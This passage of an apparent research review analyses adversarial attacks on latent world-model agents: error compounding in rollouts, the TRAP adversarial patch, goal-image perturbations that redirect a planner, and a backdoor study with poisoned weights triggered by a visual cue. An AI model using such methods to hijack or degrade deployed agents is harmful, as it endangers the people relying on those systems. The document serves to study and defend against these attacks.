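The first term comes from the attack and the second from the model. With $e = 0.02$, the second term after five steps is at most 0.07 for $L = 0.8$, 0.10 for $L = 1$ and 0.15 for $L = 1.2$. Over a long rollout with $L = 0.8$, the first term fades towards zero, but the second can approach 0.1 because the model adds a new error at every step.

Asadi and colleagues prove a version of the second term in which $L$ can be the smaller of the model's constant and the real environment's, provided the one-step error is small everywhere. For deterministic linear models, no tighter bound of this kind is possible. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same pattern for latent dynamics: the error stays bounded when $L < 1$, grows at most linearly when $L = 1$, and has a bound that grows geometrically when $L > 1$. *A Survey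 on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the compounding of prediction errors mainly to training unconstrained models on prediction loss.

These results concern the model's mistakes, and a low $e$ is little help in predicting the effect of an attack. Developers measure $e$ on real frames, but an attack may move the latent state to a region where the dynamics model had no training data. The model's behavior there affects $L$ but not $e$, so a model that is very accurate on real frames may still amplify an encoder error.

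Ordinary prediction error, without an attack, depends heavily on the task. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares rollouts with the encoder's latent states for recorded clips. After one planner step, the rollout error was 6.6% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. It was 9.0% after five steps and 18.9% after fifteen. The absolute error probably grew faster than these ratios, since a scene tends to move further from its starting point over time.

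In *LePlanner* (2026), error also accumulated gradually on Push-T, but not in TwoRooms, a navigation task in which a wall with a doorway divides the space. There the squared latent error jumped from 0.101 in the first block of the plan to about 1.85. The predicted agent had stalled against the wall, while the real one had gone through the doorway. This experiment did not include an attack, but a slightly wrong starting position could have the same effect near a doorway, for the same reason as in the grid example.

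### Whether dynamics models amplify or absorb the error

Park and colleagues argue that encoder errors compound over the planning horizon. Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026) start from nearly the opposite position in *TRAP*, writing that learned dynamics and planning can "absorb or wash out" shallow perturbations. They give this as a reason older attacks on single predictions or latent states work poorly against these agents. The inequality allows both outcomes, so we have to look at how trained dynamics models behave to find out which one occurs.

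An accurate dynamics model cannot shrink every difference between latent states. In Push-T, the block stays where it is until the disc touches it, so two latent states that differ only in the block's position should remain different throughout a rollout in which the disc doesn't touch the block. A model that reduced this difference by a fifth at each step would lose two thirds of it after five steps, and its predictions would be wrong for clean images too. If an attack causes the encoder to encode a plausible but false position for the block, an accurate dynamics model will preserve the error.

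In some physical systems, an accurate model has to amplify small differences in the starting state. A pole balanced upright, for example, falls left or right depending on a tiny initial tilt. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested a planner on CartPole, where a moving cart has to swing a pole up and balance it. They added noise to the encoder and used the exact simulator as the dynamics model, so any error in the rollouts had to come from the encoder. Over 30 steps, the predicted latent states diverged sharply from those the encoder later produced, even though the physical state of the cart and pole could still be recovered accurately from a single latent state. Because the noise was random, the test shows amplification of encoder error in general but does not measure the effect of a calculated attack.

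An error's effect is harder to predict when the resulting latent state corresponds to no real scene. Training on recorded frames never shows the dynamics model such states, so it may pull them back towards familiar ones or push them further away. The washing-out that Duan and colleagues describe seems most plausible for these errors. *Koopman Dreamer* (2026) adds some damping by capping how much the linear core of the latent dynamics can stretch a vector. A cap well below 1 suppresses perturbations, while a cap near 1 preserves slowly changing information that the agent may need. The resulting bound on rollout error is local and depends on assumptions about the rest of the dynamics model.

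Duan and colleagues also measured the distance between clean and attacked latent states, using a visible patch they had optimised to change how the agent ranks its rollouts. The distance rose quickly over the first few steps and stayed large for the rest of the rollout. This doesn't contradict their remark about shallow perturbations, because they had trained the patch on whole rollouts, which favours lasting effects. The result shows that learned dynamics don't reliably protect against an attacker who takes them into account.

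A steady $L$, whether above or below 1, doesn't explain the levelling-off either. A likely explanation is that latent states occupy a limited region, so two rollouts can separate only until they are about as far apart as the states for two unrelated situations. If the agent's policy chose different actions in the two rollouts, that would also have widened the gap.

### Training the encoder and dynamics model together against visual changes

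Park and colleagues built a method called VIGOR on their account. VIGOR leaves the planner unchanged and adds two training measures, one for the encoder's initial error, $d_0$ in the inequality, and one for how the dynamics model changes that error over $k$ steps.

During training, every image receives a weak alteration, a random shift of a few pixels. Half of the images in each batch also receive a strong one, in which the program blends in an unrelated photograph at equal weight. The first latent state of a training rollout comes from this mixed batch. The dynamics model rolls it forward for three steps, and the loss compares each prediction with the encoding of the real later frame, to which only the weak alteration applies:

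$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dynamics}} = \lVert P(\hat{z}^{\,m}_{t}, a_t) - \mathrm{sg}(z^{w}_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The superscript $m$ marks the mixed batch and $w$ the weakly altered images. Stop-gradient (sg) means training treats the target as fixed and adjusts only the prediction. Because the same loss applies at all three steps, it also penalizes the effect of an initial error on later predictions.

A second loss acts on the encoder alone. It compares the strongly altered version of a frame, marked $ws$, with the weakly altered version of the same frame, after scaling both latent vectors to length 1:

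$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{encoder}} = \left\lVert \frac{z^{ws}_t}{\lVert z^{ws}_t \rVert} - \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{z^{w}_t}{\lVert z^{w}_t \rVert}\right) \right\rVert^2$$

Together, the losses encourage contraction only between views of the same situation. A low $L$ everywhere would also push the dynamics model to merge different situations.

Park and colleagues trained agents on ordinary scenes and tested them, without further training, under changed colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. They used six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), a set of simulated control problems, and four from Robosuite, which simulates robot arms. On DMC, VIGOR raised TD-MPC2's average return from 599.1 to 777.6 and DreamerV3's from 635.3 to 767.8. On Robosuite, it raised TD-MPC2's average return from 40.2 to 131.8 and DreamerV3's from 64.3 to 98.1. DreamerV3's gain on Robosuite came mostly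 from the door-opening task, where its return rose from 35.0 to 175.2. Its return on the cube-lifting task fell from 23.7 to 12.6.

An ablation tested which loss mattered by removing each in turn on two tasks per benchmark, using the TD-MPC2 version. The shares below are rounded down.

| Version | DMC return | Share of full VIGOR | Robosuite return | Share of full VIGOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VIGOR | 822.5 | 100% | 238.3 | 100% |
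| Without the encoder loss | 770.2 | 93% | 211.0 | 88% |
| Without the dynamics loss | 734.3 | 89% | 111.1 | 46% |
| Without either | 626.5 | 76% | 79.2 | 33% |

The dynamics loss matters more on Robosuite, where the visual changes are more severe. Park and colleagues conclude that aligning the encoder's outputs is not enough if the dynamics model can amplify the remaining differences. The ablation supports this only in part, because training holds only the target fixed. The dynamics loss therefore adjusts both the encoder and the dynamics model, and removing the loss weakens both. Some of the drop to 46% may come from larger initial errors rather than faster error growth.

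Their direct evidence for diverging rollouts comes from two-dimensional projections made with UMAP, a method for plotting high-dimensional data. In these plots, TD-MPC2's rollouts scatter when the scene changes, while VIGOR's stay close together. Without the dynamics loss, the starting points partly cluster but the rollouts spread. Without the encoder loss, the rollouts are compact but start from displaced positions. This matches the two-level account, but UMAP does not preserve distances faithfully, so the plots cannot be used to estimate $L$ or the rate at which the gap grew.

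A comparison with an agent that has no dynamics model gives the compounding argument only modest support. TD-MPC2 scored lowest of the eight baseline agents on both benchmarks, but several of the others had special training for unfamiliar scenes. DrQ-v2, a model-free agent without that training, averaged 626.1 on DMC and 41.0 on Robosuite, against TD-MPC2's 599.1 and 40.2. The gap would probably be wider if compounding over the horizon were the main cause of failure, although the two agents also differ in other ways.

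Park and colleagues also trained VIGOR with rollouts of three, five and ten steps on one task from each benchmark. The longer rollouts slowed learning, but final returns were similar. A stronger test of compounding errors would be to lengthen the rollouts of an unprotected agent and measure how its losses under changed scenes grow.

In DreamerV3, the second level is the memory instead of a rollout, so VIGOR aligns the probability distributions that the memory produces from weakly and strongly altered images.

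None of these tests included an attacker, and VIGOR's protection has limits even against natural changes. When Park and colleagues rotated the camera, returns dropped sharply for all the agents.

### One altered image and several possible futures

The bound applies to any fixed sequence of actions, but an attacker often won't know which actions the agent will try. In *BadWorld*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2026) studied this difficulty in video world models, which generate the future frames themselves. These models take a starting image and a series of controls, such as camera movements or game commands, and produce a video in segments, each of which depends on the earlier ones.

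The models generate each segment by turning random noise into a clean picture over several steps. At each step, a network predicts a velocity, the direction and amount the noisy picture should change. Shen and colleagues used PGD to find a perturbation of the starting image that makes this velocity small. The model then removes too little noise, and the frames come out grey and badly structured. The attack doesn't need a recording of the correct future. It samples new controls during the optimization so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one path.

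For each of two models, 100 images were attacked, and three videos were generated per image under different controls. The attack budget was 0.05, or about 13 colour levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For comparison, the experiment also included random noise with the same mean and variance as the attack.

| Model | Measure | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Image quality (higher is better) | 0.690 | 0.680 | 0.513 |
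| Astra | Geometric inconsistency (lower is better) | 0.151 | 0.150 | 0.264 |
| Matrix-Game-2.0 | Image quality (higher is better) | 0.648 | 0.647 | 0.442 |
| Matrix-Game-2.0 | Geometric inconsistency (lower is better) | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.204 |

The noise had almost no effect on the videos, while the attack damaged them on average across the different controls. Shen and colleagues also searched for the camera paths that best resisted the perturbation and optimised against those. This barely changed the result on Astra, where geometric inconsistency rose from 0.264 to 0.265. Sampling controls at random had already produced a perturbation that worked across many paths.

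Shen and colleagues attribute the damage to errors that build up from segment to segment, but they did not measure that growth. In their models, each segment depends directly on the starting image as well as on the earlier segments, so the perturbation can affect late frames without passing through all the intermediate ones. In LeWorldModel or TD-MPC2, the image enters a rollout only through the encoded input, and every later effect has to pass through the dynamics model. *BadWorld* supports the claim that an attacker can spoil predictions without knowing the actions, but because of this difference it is weaker evidence of how errors grow in a compact latent rollout. It also did not test whether a planner would choose worse actions as a result.

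### When a bad rollout does not mean bad behaviour

An agent may still perform well when its predictions are wrong. In the CartPole test with a noisy encoder, reward could stay high even as the rollouts became inaccurate. Similarly, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that trained TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 agents, with no added noise, earned high rewards from images even though their rollouts were poor after only a few steps.

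To find out why, they removed TD-MPC2's reward predictor, value predictor and policy, and planned with its latent dynamics alone. Reward then fell sharply for the image-based agents on CartPole and on a pendulum task. The removed parts had been compensating for inaccurate dynamics. LeWorldModel has no such parts, so an error that is still present at the last predicted step enters its planner's cost directly.

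*BadWAM* (2026) describes the opposite case in attacks on world-action models, which generate robot actions together with a predicted future. Small changes to the camera image shifted the actions the robot carried out, while the predicted future stayed comparatively stable.

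## How search-based planners turn a wrong latent state into a wrong action

A planner scores every rollout, but it uses the scores only to compare plans. An attack can distort every prediction without changing the agent's action, as long as the same plan still scores best. A much smaller distortion can change the action if two very different plans have nearly equal scores.

### How large a lead the best plan needs

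Suppose that the planner compares a fixed set of plans and executes the cheapest. Plan $i$ costs $C_i$ when the images are clean and $C_i + e_i$ when an attacker has altered one of them. If no cost moves by more than $\eta$, and plan 1 leads every other plan by more than $2\eta$, then

$$C_1 + e_1 \le C_1 + \eta < C_i - \eta \le C_i + e_i$$

and plan 1 still wins. The lead has to be twice $\eta$ because the attack may raise the winner's cost and lower a rival's at the same time. With $\eta = 0.2$, a lead of 0.5 is safe, while a lead of 0.3 may not be. The same rule holds for agents that maximise a predicted reward, with the signs reversed.

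This guarantee is cautious. An attack that adds 10 to every cost has an $\eta$ of 10, yet it alters nothing, because the differences between plans stay the same. The spread of the errors is a better guide to the harm. If the planner picks plan $j$ instead of plan 1, then $C_j + e_j \le C_1 + e_1$, and so

$$C_j - C_1 \le e_1 - e_j \le \max_i e_i - \min_i e_i$$

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, apply this bound to a model's ordinary prediction errors. An error common to all plans cancels, and the loss from choosing the wrong plan can't exceed the range of errors across the set. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) makes a similar point about training. Training rewards accurate predictions of recorded futures, but a planner has to compare possible futures, most of which never happened, and needs the differences between them to be right. The paper measures failure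 by regret, which is the physical error of the plan the model rates best minus the smallest physical error in the same set.

CEM and MPPI don't simply execute the cheapest plan in a fixed set. CEM averages the 30 cheapest of its 300 samples, so the order within those 30 is irrelevant. An attack has to change which samples belong to the group, and exchanging a few near-ties at the cut-off will usually do little. MPPI, the planner in TD-MPC2, averages the sampled plans with weights that grow exponentially with the predicted return $J_i$:

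$$w_i = \frac{\exp(J_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(J_j/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how heavily the average weights high returns. Adding the same amount to every return leaves the weights unchanged, but widening the gaps between returns changes the weights, and usually the action, even if the ranking stays the same.

The planner can also rank plans wrongly without an attack. In the TwoRoom navigation task, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* compares the squared latent distance that the planner minimizes with the true distance to the goal. The latent distance stops rising at a true distance of about 80 arena units and falls beyond about 120, so an agent far from the goal can reduce it by moving farther away. Where the latent distance is flat, plans with quite different outcomes score similarly, and a small latent error may reorder them.

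A cost function also doesn't have to measure distance accurately to rank plans well. The same study trained one on the number of frames separating two images. Its correlation with spatial distance was 0.819, compared with 0.990 for a readout of position, but it produced better plans. It was 24% higher for crossing the dividing wall, while squared latent distance was 4% lower.

### What a shifted goal does to the comparison

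The rule given earlier for a shifted goal follows from LeWorldModel's squared-distance cost. With $\hat z$ for the last latent state of a rollout and $\Delta$ for the shift of the encoded goal $z_g$, the cost becomes

$$\lVert \hat z - (z_g + \Delta) \rVert^2 = \lVert \hat z - z_g \rVert^2 - 2(\hat z - z_g)\cdot\Delta + \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

Now subtract the cost of plan $b$ from the cost of plan $a$. The terms $2 z_g\cdot\Delta$ and $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ are the same for both plans and cancel, so the difference changes by

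$$-2(\hat z_a - \hat z_b)\cdot\Delta$$

Suppose a latent space has two coordinates, plan A ends at (1, 0), and plan B ends at (0, 1).

| Encoded goal | Shift | Cost of A | Cost of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | none | 0.05 | 1.45 | A |
| (0.5, 0.6) | (−0.4, 0.4) | 0.61 | 0.41 | B |
| (1.3, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.45 | 1.85 | A |

Both shifts have a length of 0.57. The first is parallel to the line from A to B. It raises the cost of A minus the cost of B from −1.4 to 0.2, so B now has the lower cost. The second is perpendicular to that line and raises both costs by 0.4, so the difference stays at −1.4 and A still has the lower cost.

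The shortest shift that produces a tie moves the goal to the nearest point equally far from A and B. Its length is the lead divided by twice the distance between the two end states, here 1.4 / (2 × 1.414), or about 0.495. An attacker who knows the end states can therefore calculate the direction and minimum size of the latent shift. Whether a perturbation within the pixel budget can produce that shift depends on the encoder.

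CEM can also consider plans other than A and B. It resamples around the best-scoring plans, so after the first shift it looks for plans that end near (0.5, 0.6). If the false goal corresponds to a reachable scene, the planner can bring about the attacker's outcome even when it searches well and its dynamics model is accurate. Bhosikar and colleagues rely on this when they attack LeWorldModel's goal image.

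An altered camera frame puts an error in the latent state from which every rollout starts. Different actions generally carry this error forward differently, so the end states move by different amounts, and an attacker can't predict from the encoder alone which plan the planner will choose. If the error moved every end state by the same vector $v$, the effect on the costs would be the same as shifting the goal by $-v$.

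### TRAP, an attack on the scores of imagined futures

TRAP, published by Duan and colleagues in May 2026, attacks the ranking of rollouts. They observed that a few rollouts score much higher than the rest, and reasoned that an attacker should concentrate on those. The attack places the same visible patch, covering 9% of the image, in every frame. The attacker optimises the patch on observations from a few recorded episodes, with full access to the agent's weights.

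Let $J_{b,k}$ be the score of rollout $b$ at predicted step $k$, and $\Delta J_{b,k}$ the change in that score when the patch is present. Each optimisation step works as follows:

1. Within each rollout, select the steps with the highest clean scores.
2. Average $\Delta J_{b,k}$ over the selected steps to get one number, $S_b$, for the rollout.
3. Combine the numbers with a softmin, a smooth version of the minimum, and adjust the patch to lower the result.

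Two penalties, which Duan and colleagues call gates, apply to every step of every rollout. One grows when the patch raises a score, and the other when the patch lowers a score by more than a set margin $\beta$. Other terms keep the patch smooth and limit its strength.

The table compares TRAP with a random patch. The drops are average percentages of the clean return, and a negative drop means the agent did slightly better with the patch.

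| Agent | Task | Clean return | Return with TRAP | Drop with TRAP | Drop with random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Cheetah-run | 635.3 | 10.4 | 98.4% | 9.3% |
| TD-MPC2 | Walker-walk | 951.2 | 72.7 | 92.4% | 1.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | Hopper-hop | 304.2 | 0.0 | 99.8% | 51.2% |
| DreamerV3 | Cheetah-run | 889.4 | 656.1 | 22.8% | −0.4% |
| DreamerV3 | Walker-walk | 966.6 | 787.8 | 18.5% | −0.2% |
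| DreamerV3 | Humanoid-walk | 800.0 | 231.8 | 69.8% | 3.1% |
| DreamerV3 | Dog-run | 368.6 | 330.2 | 9.8% | −0.3% |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter, a survival game | 12.9 | 4.6 | 63.2% | −0.1% |
| DreamerV3 | Seaquest | 6,611.2 | 165.2 | 97.5% | 97.2% |
| DreamerV3 | Pong | 20.3 | −13.1 | 164.5% | 151.8% |
| DreamerV3 | Breakout | 293.5 | 2.0 | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| DreamerV3 | Space Invaders | 8,787.9 | 586.1 | 93.3% | 90.4% |

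The evidence is strongest for TD-MPC2. On cheetah-run and walker-walk, the optimised pattern destroyed almost all of the return, while a random one did little harm. Some DreamerV3 tasks, such as humanoid-walk and Crafter, show a similar contrast with smaller losses. On the four Atari games at the bottom of the table, random patches already did most of the damage. Optimising the patch added only 0.3 points on Seaquest and 1.7 on Breakout, so those results say little about ranking. (Pong's drop can exceed 100% because its scores can be negative.)

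Duan and colleagues also report an attack success rate, the share of episodes in which the return with the patch is below the clean return. This rate is a much worse measure of harm than the returns themselves because it counts any decrease, however small. Returns vary from one episode to the next, so a patch with no effect should succeed about half the time. Random patches scored between 43.9% and 50.0% on the four DreamerV3 tasks where their average drop in return was close to zero. On TD-MPC2's cheetah-run, a random patch reached 90.0% with an average drop of only 9.3%.

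### Whether TRAP attacks the ranking

The selection in step 1 happens within each rollout, so every rollout contributes its own best steps to the loss, including rollouts that the planner would have rejected anyway. Duan and colleagues instead describe TRAP as suppressing the few top rollouts. The softmin doesn't correct this mismatch. By the usual definition, it gives the most weight to the lowest $S_b$, which belongs to the rollout that the patch has already suppressed most, whereas they say it emphasises the rollouts that are hardest to suppress.

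The loss also has no term that compares one rollout with another. The two penalties push every score change into the range from $-\beta$ to 0. A patch that lowered every score by exactly $\beta$ would incur neither penalty and would do well on the main loss, but it would leave the order of the rollouts unchanged. When Duan and colleagues plotted each rollout's rank with and without the patch, many rollouts had changed rank, probably because a disturbed latent state affects the scores of different rollouts unequally. If so, the reordering is a side effect of lowering the scores.

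The ablation used a weaker patch (a budget of 32 instead of 64) and leaves the same question open. The full method reduced returns by 41.4% on average, and removing both penalties still reduced them by 31.3%. Without the main loss, the attack almost stopped working, which Duan and colleagues take as evidence for targeting the high-scoring tail. But this result is expected, because the remaining terms only limit score changes and restrain the patch, so nothing pushes the scores down. A fairer test would keep the attack but average $\Delta J_{b,k}$ over all steps instead of the selected ones.

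DreamerV3 uses its imagined rollouts to train a policy, as Hansen and colleagues note, and doesn't rank them at run time. Lower imagined scores therefore can't directly change its actions, although Duan and colleagues treat both DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 as choosing actions by comparing imagined futures. On cheetah-run and walker-walk, the two tasks that both agents performed, TRAP reduced TD-MPC2's return by more than 90% and DreamerV3's by about 20%. This fits the difference in how they choose actions, but the agents also have different encoders and memories, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of run-time ranking.

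The patch's budget of 64 isn't comparable with the pixel budgets of other attacks either. In the paper's formula, the budget limits the patch's own values and the patch replaces the pixels underneath it, so a replaced pixel can change by more than 64 levels.

Duan and colleagues call TRAP a backdoor, a term that normally means a weakness planted in a model before its release. TRAP does not change the weights or the training data, so it is an adversarial patch. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) studied an actual backdoor in *When the World Lies*. Their attacker releases poisoned world-model weights, which behave almost normally until a chosen visual trigger appears. For LeWorldModel, the poisoning changes the costs so that CEM itself finds the attacker's action. In their strongest settings, the trigger determined the action at every step. Switching to unpoisoned weights removes a backdoor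 but does not stop TRAP, which works against unmodified weights.

Riaño and colleagues also tested whether an attacker can dictate an agent's action by moving the latent state alone. In their attack on Dreamer-type agents, they trained the encoder to map images containing a trigger to a chosen latent state and altered the dynamics around that state. When they left out either part, the agent no longer took the attacker's chosen action. A perturbation that controls only the encoder's output may therefore degrade an agent's behaviour without letting the attacker choose the action.

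### How a longer search can find worse plans

A planner can choose a bad plan even when every image is clean. Some plans score well because they work, and others because the model overestimates them. Each round of CEM keeps the highest-scoring samples without distinguishing the two, so overrated plans can accumulate. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same process, in which optimisation keeps returning to action sequences where the model's error happens to improve the score.

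*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often this happens by executing the plan after every CEM round, each time from the original starting position. On 148 problems from DINO-WM's Wall task, in which the agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. Meanwhile the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and wherever the two could be compared, the model gave the failing plan the lower cost.

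In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plans failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems already solved. In the other six, they failed on at most 8%. With LeWorldModel, they failed on 47% of these problems in Reacher, a task with a jointed arm, and 8% in Push-T. With DINO-WM, they failed on none in Push-T.

Tian and colleagues call the failing plans adversarial, although no attacker is involved, because the planner changes actions to lower a predicted cost much as an image attacker changes pixels to alter a network's output. On Wall, the predicted cost barely separated failing plans from successful ones, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Limiting the actions to the range in the training data reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%, but it left the share on a cube-moving task at 16%. Those misleading plans combined ordinary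 actions in ways that the model mispredicted.

Much of the damage on Wall came from a fault in the released training data. The stored position labels record only half the movement shown in the frames. The model therefore underestimated how far an action moves the agent, and the misleading plans contained actions that were too large. After fine-tuning on corrected labels, success rose from 0.39 to 0.82 and the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%. The Wall figures show how badly one systematic error can mislead a search, but they aren't typical of latent world models.

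### Reading the actions back from the prediction

The remedy that Tian and colleagues propose, the round-trip check, tests whether a plan's actions agree with its own predicted states. The dynamics models in the study predict one latent state for every block of five actions. A small additional network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. The planner then adds a penalty for any mismatch:

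$$\tilde C = C + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert \hat s(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s_t \rVert^2$$

Here $s_t$ is the sum of the planned actions in block $t$, $\hat s$ is the network's estimate, $H$ is the number of blocks, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The network estimates only the sum because many different blocks of actions connect the same two states. In TwoRoom, the network predicted the sums almost perfectly, but a similar network predicted individual actions no better than guessing their average would.

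With the check, CEM's success rate on Wall after 30 rounds rose from 0.39 to 0.76, and planning took 0.2% longer. Stopping CEM at its best round would have raised success only to 0.56. On the cube task, the check raised success from 0.64 to 0.79. It did not significantly improve the six combinations that lost few problems, and some results were lower with it. For example, DINO-WM scored 0.92 on the point maze instead of 1.00.

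Replanning removes most of the check's benefit on Wall. The standard procedure for that task stops each search after ten rounds, just before the plans start to deteriorate, and lets the agent plan again from a new image. With this procedure, CEM succeeded on 88% of the problems without the check and 89% with it. On the cube task, the check still helped, raising success from 70% to 81%.

The check was not designed for altered images and would probably miss an attack on the goal image. The agent would start from a correct latent state and could plan a consistent route to the wrong place, so its actions would match the predicted states.

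### Poor ranking and poor search

Liu and colleagues found a similar divergence in a planner that improves its actions by gradient descent. Write the predicted cost of a plan as its true cost minus the amount $u(a)$ by which the model underestimates it. The planner then moves the actions in the direction

$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}}(a) = -\nabla C_{\text{true}}(a) + \nabla u(a)$$

The first term improves the plan, while the second increases the model's mistake. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, the true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first ten steps. After 90 steps it had risen to 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling.

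The next test measured how well the same model ranks plans from different sources. At each of 300 saved states, it executed eight plans per source and compared the model's ranking with the real one. Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the plans | Rank correlation | Model picks the best plan | True error of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 |
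| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| Network trained to propose plans for a goal | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 |

The model ranked ordinary plans moderately well but heavily optimised plans no better than chance. The ranking margin is of little use for these, since a plan with a large predicted lead can still be one of the worst. Good ranking isn't enough either. The recorded actions came from similar starting states but didn't aim at the goal, so even the chosen ones ended further from it.

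More effective search can still help. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) attributes many reported failures to CEM missing good plans. Standard CEM draws each of the five actions in a block independently, so their effects partly cancel. Only a fifth of the variation in its samples is in the block's average action, compared with 79% in the Push-T training data. The paper's alternative draws one action per block and repeats it five times, with the same model, cost function and number of rollouts.

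Over 1,188 episodes with three families of world models, this change cut failures from 135 to 61. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore avoidable without changing the model, or 38% at the 95% lower confidence bound. On Wall with DINO-WM, failures fell from 13 to 2 in 150 episodes. These results don't contradict those of Tian and colleagues, because Yin and colleagues used the standard procedure, with ten rounds per search and replanning.

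Repeating actions can also lead a planner to choose plans whose outcomes the model mispredicts. When Yin and colleagues tried repeated actions with a planner that executes its single best-scoring sample instead of an average of good ones, successes on Push-T fell from 52 to 34 out of 96. In the 24 tasks they examined closely, the median predicted cost was 0.132, but the median cost of the state the agent reached was 0.535. Over a third of the planned movements lay outside the training range, compared with 0.7% when CEM used repeated actions. Averaging many good samples apparently keeps CEM's plans closer to the training range.

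*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines in theory whether a better model could rule such errors out. It calls a model exploitable if the model prefers one policy to another while reality has the opposite preference. On the set of all stationary policies, every model that ranks policies at all is exploitable unless its order is exactly right. Large reversals are easier to exclude. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's next-state probabilities differ from the real ones by at most $d$ in total variation, no reversal can exceed $m$ on both sides as long as

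$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{m/d}$$

With $d = 0.0001$, this excludes reversals larger than 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.9$, but only those larger than 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the same model error can do more harm when the planner looks further ahead. The proofs cover finite sets of states and actions, so they don't apply directly to continuous latent states.

### Attacked images combined with a long search

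No published experiment appears to both alter the image and vary how long the planner searches. Tian and colleagues used only clean images, and Bhosikar and colleagues kept CEM at 30 rounds in their attacks.

The two effects could reinforce or counteract each other. If an attack moves the current latent state into unfamiliar territory, the dynamics model may make larger errors there, and a longer search could find more of them. If the attack creates a plausible false goal and the model is accurate, a longer search should bring the agent closer to the attacker's target. But if the model is inaccurate, extra rounds may produce a plan that reaches neither the real goal nor the false one, which would hurt the agent but make the attack less precise. Executing the plan after every CEM round, on clean and attacked images of the same problems, would distinguish these cases. Push-T would be a good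 place to start, since LeWorldModel's planner loses few solved problems there without an attack.

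## What happens when the goal image or camera image is altered: the LeWorldModel experiments

In November 2026, Bhosikar and colleagues used the published LeWorldModel weights to show how altering the pixels an encoder receives can lead to a failed task. They measured how the encoder represents a scene, changed that representation with small perturbations to the image, and let the unmodified planner act on the result. Most of their work uses Push-T, a task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block.

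### How the encoder represents the block

One LeWorldModel experiment compared 4,000 scenes with copies rendered with a single change to the disc's position, the block's position or the block's angle. Moving the block by one pixel shifted the latent state by 0.82 on average, compared with 0.28 for the disc. For comparison, the latent states of two unrelated scenes are typically 19.7 apart.

The shift does not keep growing at that rate. It reached 59% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes when the block had moved 16 pixels, and 88% at 32 pixels. In a second test, copying the block's position and angle from one scene into another reproduced 99% of the mean squared latent distance between the two scenes, while copying only the disc's position reproduced 44%. Because the shift levels off, these figures are not shares of a total, and they add up to more than 100%. A large change to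 the block is enough to put two scenes about as far apart as unrelated ones, but the disc's position also affects the distance.

The block's direction in latent space also rotates as the block moves. Bhosikar and colleagues compared the latent state's initial direction with the direction of its total shift after a longer move. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean the latent state follows a straight line. For the block, the similarity was at least 0.90 after 2 to 4 pixels, 0.65 after 16 and 0.28 after 32. For the disc, it stayed near 0.88 up to 16 pixels.

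The encoder does not store the block's position in a small, fixed set of latent directions. Across all scenes, 52 of the roughly 101 dimensions that the encoder uses were needed to capture 90% of the position's effect on the latent, and those 52 also captured 60% of the disc's effect. Within any one scene, however, the directions for the block and the disc are almost at right angles. An attacker who computes a new perturbation for each image can therefore change the block's encoded position while leaving the disc's mostly unchanged.

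### Whether physical state barely affects latent distance

Three months earlier, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*. For pairs of Push-T frames, they measured the squared latent distance and the squared difference in physical state (the positions of the disc and block, and the block's angle). The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 for LeWorldModel and 0.70 for DINO-WM. They concluded that the physical state can be easy to read from a latent vector yet barely affect the distances between vectors.

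Their argument is that a readout network can magnify a weak coordinate, whereas Euclidean distance takes each coordinate at its actual size. They prove the point with an example. Suppose that $m$ of the $d$ latent coordinates hold the state variables multiplied by $\alpha$, and the others hold unrelated values of typical size 1. The correlation between squared latent distance and squared state distance is then

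$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{d-m}{\alpha^4 m}}}$$

As $\alpha$ shrinks, $\rho$ approaches zero, although dividing by $\alpha$ still recovers the state exactly. But $\rho$ is also low when the encoder doesn't shrink the state ($\alpha = 1$). With 192 coordinates and six state variables, the formula then gives 0.18. The comparison with 0.13 is rough because the formula uses ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation, but 0.13 alone does not show that the encoder gives the state unusually little weight.

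Bhosikar and colleagues attribute the low figure mainly to the levelling-off. Most random pairs of scenes are far apart, where latent distance hardly changes with physical distance. They sorted 6.3 million pairs by how much their physical states differed:

| Pairs of scenes | Median distance between the blocks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51 pixels | 0.16 |
| Closest 0.1% | 4 pixels | 0.57 |
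| Closest 5% | 14 pixels | 0.41 |
| Remaining 95% | 53 pixels | 0.11 |

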